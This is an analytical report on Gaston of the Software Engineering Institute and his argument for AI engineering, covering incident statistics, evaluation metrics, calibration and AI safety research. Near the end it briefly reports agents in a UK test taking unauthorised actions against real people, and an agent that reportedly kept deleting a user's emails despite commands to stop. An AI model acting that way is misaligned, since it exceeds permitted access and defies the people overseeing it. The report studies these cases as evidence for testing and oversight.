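Results are nearly as hard to find. The Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025), a podcast with Gaston, introduces the division by its purpose, which is to deliver "reliable and secure AI capabilities to warfighters". The 2019 practices and the 2021 white papers are products that anyone can read, but the practices and xBD are older than the division. The announcements of CaTE and AISIRT describe plans and don't give the number of systems tested or incidents handled.

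A small example of the SEI's AI work dates from April 2026. Major Gabrielle Nesburg, an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University, built a working AI prototype to solve a problem she had met in the field. The university reported that the SEI helped develop it but did not mention which division was involved.

An outsider cannot tell from this evidence whether the division is successful or mediocre, and the SEI's own praise does not help much. Much of the division's work is for defence customers, who may have good reasons to keep it private.

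Nielsen, the SEI director who created the AI Division, is now handing over to Jason Brown after a search that Carnegie Mellon University announced in February 2026. The university credited Nielsen with more than tripling the institute's annual funding. Brown will partly determine how much of the SEI's money and attention goes to AI.

### Who founded AI engineering?

INSA calls Gaston a founder of AI engineering, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Michael Mattarock* lists "launching the discipline of AI Engineering" among Mattarock's accomplishments at the SEI, along with launching AISIRT and growing the AI Division. Mattarock was the SEI's technical director for AI mission and engagement. He is now the university's executive director for national security research and still works closely with the SEI in that role.

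The two claims are compatible, since INSA wrote "a founder", not "the founder". Mattarock's title suggests he dealt with government sponsors and partners, which someone would have needed to do for a national initiative. Both texts are also promotional biographies, which rarely describe each person's contribution.

Others can also claim some credit for developing AI engineering. Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya published their eleven practices more than a year before the initiative launched. In 2021 Edwards described Dzombak, who presented the white papers to the press, as leading the institute's work on AI engineering. Eric Heim, a co-author of xBD, and Carol Smith, a specialist in human-machine interaction, also worked on AI at the SEI in these years, but the announcements of the initiative and the division do not mention them. Outside the SEI, the Defense Innovation Board was already writing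 about cultivating "the field of AI engineering".

Gaston ran the centre that, in Carnegie Mellon University's words, "initiated and nurtured AI engineering at the SEI". He also spoke for the national initiative at its launch and has directed the AI Division since it began. This is good evidence that he was one of the main people behind the SEI's programme, but much weaker evidence that he founded a discipline. In 2025 the university claimed only that the SEI as a whole had "helped establish" one.

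## What Gaston has said about making AI dependable

Gaston made his fullest public case for AI engineering at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's workshop on AI for national security in November 2021, a few months after he took over the AI Division. His slides, *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (2021), share a good deal of material with the set Rachel Dzombak presented the same year, including the comparison of ordinary software with machine learning and the count of 74 incidents, so the argument is as much the division's as his.

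### Why ordinary engineering is not enough

Gaston called traditional software "analytical" but machine learning "empirical", since people have to find out what a learned system does by trying it.

Gaston described traditional software and systems engineering as "critical to building reliable AI systems", but said there were "important differences and gaps". When Carnegie Mellon University announced the division, he had likewise promised to build on the SEI's long record in software research.

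To support the second half of that claim, he quoted a paper less than two months old, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues: "we cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices". Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a learned model has no separate modules, so engineers struggle to trace an error to its cause. Engineers can test the model only on particular cases, which tells them little about untested ones, and they cannot remove its errors with a short patch. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that because safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, those for software would probably not carry over to machine learning.

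Gaston's contrast between "deterministic" traditional software and "unpredictable" machine learning is a little too neat, because a system can be both. A trained image classifier will usually give the same answer each time it gets the same picture, but nobody can predict its answer to a new picture. Large conventional programs also surprise the people who wrote them. The difference is partly one of degree, and how much new engineering AI needs depends on how big that difference is in a given system.

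### The incident record

Gaston cited 74 incidents from the AI Incident Database as evidence that "it is hard to get AI right". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had sorted them by cause, and they were the total as of 2021. The classification now covers 100 incidents, according to the database's *CSETv0*, and some are listed under more than one cause.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Incidents |
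|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system did not do what its designer or operator really intended | 45 |
| Robustness | The system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs | 35 |
| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | 16 |
| Unclear | The reports did not settle the cause | 22 |

These figures are good evidence that AI systems fail in several different ways and that no single fix will address them all, but weaker evidence that a new discipline is needed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many AI systems were in use, and Gaston gave no comparable count of failures in ordinary software. The incidents were also less relevant to his audience's work, since only 12 of the 100 involved the public sector. The harm was negligible in 46 of them, though people died in eight.

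The database has grown a lot since his talk. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI report, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. But Atherton warned against treating clusters in the database as a measure of how often something happens. For example, one large group of new entries exists because he searched Kosovo's local news.

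Researchers also sort the incidents differently now. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two main schemes. One classifies harms, and the other classifies the systems' goals, methods and failures.

The kinds of incidents people report have changed more. In the classification Gaston used, only four of the 100 incidents count as "deliberate or expected". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers the whole database, classes 51% as intentional. The definitions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the repository also found that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

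The AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, in a small check on ten incidents, every model agreed with two experts' joint verdict on causes more often than the experts had first agreed with each other.

The three types of failure in the 2021 scheme don't describe voice-cloning scams well, because the scammer's system works exactly as he wants. This is a problem for anyone who uses the scheme to describe the dangers of AI in general. It matters less for Gaston's purpose, since an agency buying a system mainly needs to know how it might fail the agency's own staff.

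### Looking past accuracy

Gaston then turned to how developers decide that a model is ready. He showed a diagram of the steps for putting a machine-learning model into use and asked, on five slides in a row, where the test and evaluation, verification and validation were. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it does the job its user needs, but a high score on a data set doesn't establish either.

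His example, from Martial Hebert, dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, was image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. Gaston named two ways to score it:

pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels ÷ all pixels

intersection over union = pixels in both the predicted and the true area ÷ pixels in either

He did not explain on the slide how a good score could mislead, but a made-up example shows how. Suppose a street picture has 1,000,000 pixels, of which a nearby pedestrian fills 9,000 and a distant one 1,000. A model that never detects pedestrians but gets everything else right still labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Its intersection over union score for pedestrians is zero, which shows the failure.

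Suppose a better model outlines the nearby person perfectly but misses the distant one. Its pixel accuracy is 99.9%, and its intersection over union for pedestrians is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.9. Both scores look excellent, but the model has missed one of the two people, and a driverless car relying on it could hit someone.

Gaston wanted developers to weigh accuracy against robustness, the computing power needed to train and run the model, the size and power supply of the device it runs on, the risks and threats it faces, and how well people can understand its results. He called this a "tradespace", an engineer's word for a set of options in which improving one quality often means losing some of another. A larger model may be more accurate but need more computing power than a small drone can carry. He gave no formula for balancing these qualities, and a general one is hard to imagine because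 the right balance depends on the mission.

He also singled out calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 images but gets only 60 right, an analyst who trusts it will face 40 errors instead of the expected ten. Gaston cited forthcoming work by Eric Heim and colleagues on measuring calibration in conditions closer to real use. That is difficult, since Hendrycks and colleagues considered calibration a greater challenge on data unlike the training data than on typical data.

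His complaint about accuracy still applies. Stanford HAI found that almost all the leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests but publish few results on safety, fairness and similar qualities.

### His use of AI safety research

Gaston took more from Hendrycks and colleagues than one quotation. On a slide headed "Mapping the needs for AI Engineering", he set their four problems beside the three types of incident failure and the SEI's three pillars (scalable, robust and secure, and human-centred AI). The four problems were:

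- robustness, or withstanding attacks and unusual events
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and finding unexpected functions in a model
- alignment, or building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify
- external safety, which a later version of the paper calls systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider risks to AI systems, such as cyberattacks

So within weeks of the paper's appearance, Gaston was treating the problems of AI safety research as ones his own field should help solve.

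But the two programmes have different aims. Hendrycks and colleagues define their field as one that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks"; long-tail risks are rare events with very large effects. They want ways to scan models for abilities that nobody meant them to have. The work areas Gaston listed under the pillars are about serving a mission reliably and securely, and he did not include unintended abilities or values that are hard to specify.

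Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that competition could push companies and regulators into shortcuts, as when Boeing rushed the 737 MAX. Gaston does not take up that argument in his slides, though he cited five headings from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that included leadership, accountability and governance. His use of the paper suggests that he found safety research useful, but it does not show whether he has the same worries about future systems as Hendrycks and colleagues.

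### Panels and a podcast

Gaston has discussed these subjects at several public events, but the SEI's published descriptions list only the topics, not his answers, and there seem to be no public transcripts.

In November 2020 Gaston led a panel with Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had taken charge of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the month before. The Software Engineering Institute said the panel would examine how the state of military AI "calls for the creation of a discipline", so the panel started from Gaston's own conclusion. It is unknown whether Groen or Cummings objected.

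His question session with Dzombak on 23 September 2021 was more practical, with the Software Engineering Institute promising advice on finding AI engineering lessons in a team's existing work. Five days later Gaston joined Steve Chien, a member of the national security commission, and Jane Pinelis, who ran AI testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The institute said their subject was how to move beyond narrow uses of AI.

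The most recent of these appearances is a half-hour podcast from September 2025 with Matt Butkovic, a technical director in the SEI's CERT Division. According to the SEI, the two discussed test and evaluation, the importance of hands-on experience with AI, and why the government needs to keep working with industry. Test and evaluation was also central to the 2021 talk. The point about hands-on experience fits that talk too, because if people can learn what a system does only by trying it, those who choose and use it should try it themselves.

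### Whether a buyer can apply it

The most practical objection to Gaston's position is that the pillars are too broad to check. One pillar is that an AI system should "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat". No buyer can accept or reject a system on that basis. A usable requirement needs a condition, a measure and a limit. For example, it could require a system to miss no more than one person in 200 in night images taken from a given height.

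Gaston could fairly reply that no single limit suits every mission, and that the pillars are meant to help a buyer work out what to ask about. He also presented two more practical tools, the SEI's ethics checklist and a set of guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit. Carol Smith of the SEI co-wrote the guidelines, which cover a project's planning, development and deployment. Using either tool can make a team confront awkward questions early, but neither sets a pass mark.

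Since then, CaTE, the SEI's joint centre with the Pentagon for measuring trust in AI, has published a guidebook for testing lethal autonomous weapons. Smith and Brigid O'Hearn have discussed guidance for defence buyers on an SEI podcast. The SEI and the consulting firm Accenture have also built a model for judging how ready an organisation is to adopt AI, with risk and governance among its eight dimensions, according to SD Times' *The AI Adoption Maturity Model*. The model does not assess the AI system the organisation wants to buy.

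Defense Department buyers also have an official guidebook on testing AI, which Sparrow and Jordan (2025) presented in *Current Guidance for Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*. The pillars therefore work best as a list of topics, with the actual checks coming from more detailed guidance.

### General-purpose models and agents

Gaston's main examples in 2021 were models built for one task, such as labelling a street scene. A general-purpose language model has no single task on which to measure accuracy, and its users can ask it almost anything. Agents are even harder to make dependable because they take actions. In the paragraph that Gaston quoted, Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that machine-learning systems might become "more agent-like" and take on open-ended tasks.

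A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty of making AI dependable. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In ten of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

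Gaston's categories can cover this. It looks like a failure of assurance, and his human-centred pillar includes "critical oversight". They can also cover a case in Atherton's list, in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop. But cases are easy to categorise after the fact, and the 2021 slides contain no method for preventing either case.

The British case also complicates Gaston's emphasis on testing, because the dangerous behaviour happened during a test. Anyone evaluating an agent has to limit what it can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it. Gaston's talk did not address these problems, but they are engineering problems, so they support his general case for a discipline.

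The SEI returned to the broader subject in April 2026 with a session on the safety and security of AI systems, listed in *SEI Webcasts* as "When Performance Isn't Enough". The title closely resembles Gaston's point about accuracy, but it is unclear whether the speakers discussed agents.

### Extreme risk, weapons and regulation

Gaston appears not to have said publicly whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whether armed forces should use autonomous weapons, or how governments should regulate AI. CaTE's guidebook shows that the SEI works on testing autonomous weapons, but it is not a statement of his views.

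His biographies offer only general aims. INSA's describes AI that is "reliable, robust, and secure", and the Software Engineering Institute's describes AI that is "reliable, responsible, safe, fair, and transparent". Neither list commits him to a position on a disputed question. This may be partly because he works for an institute that advises the Defense Department and depends on it for money. He may give his opinions in private, and his silence is not evidence that he is unconcerned.
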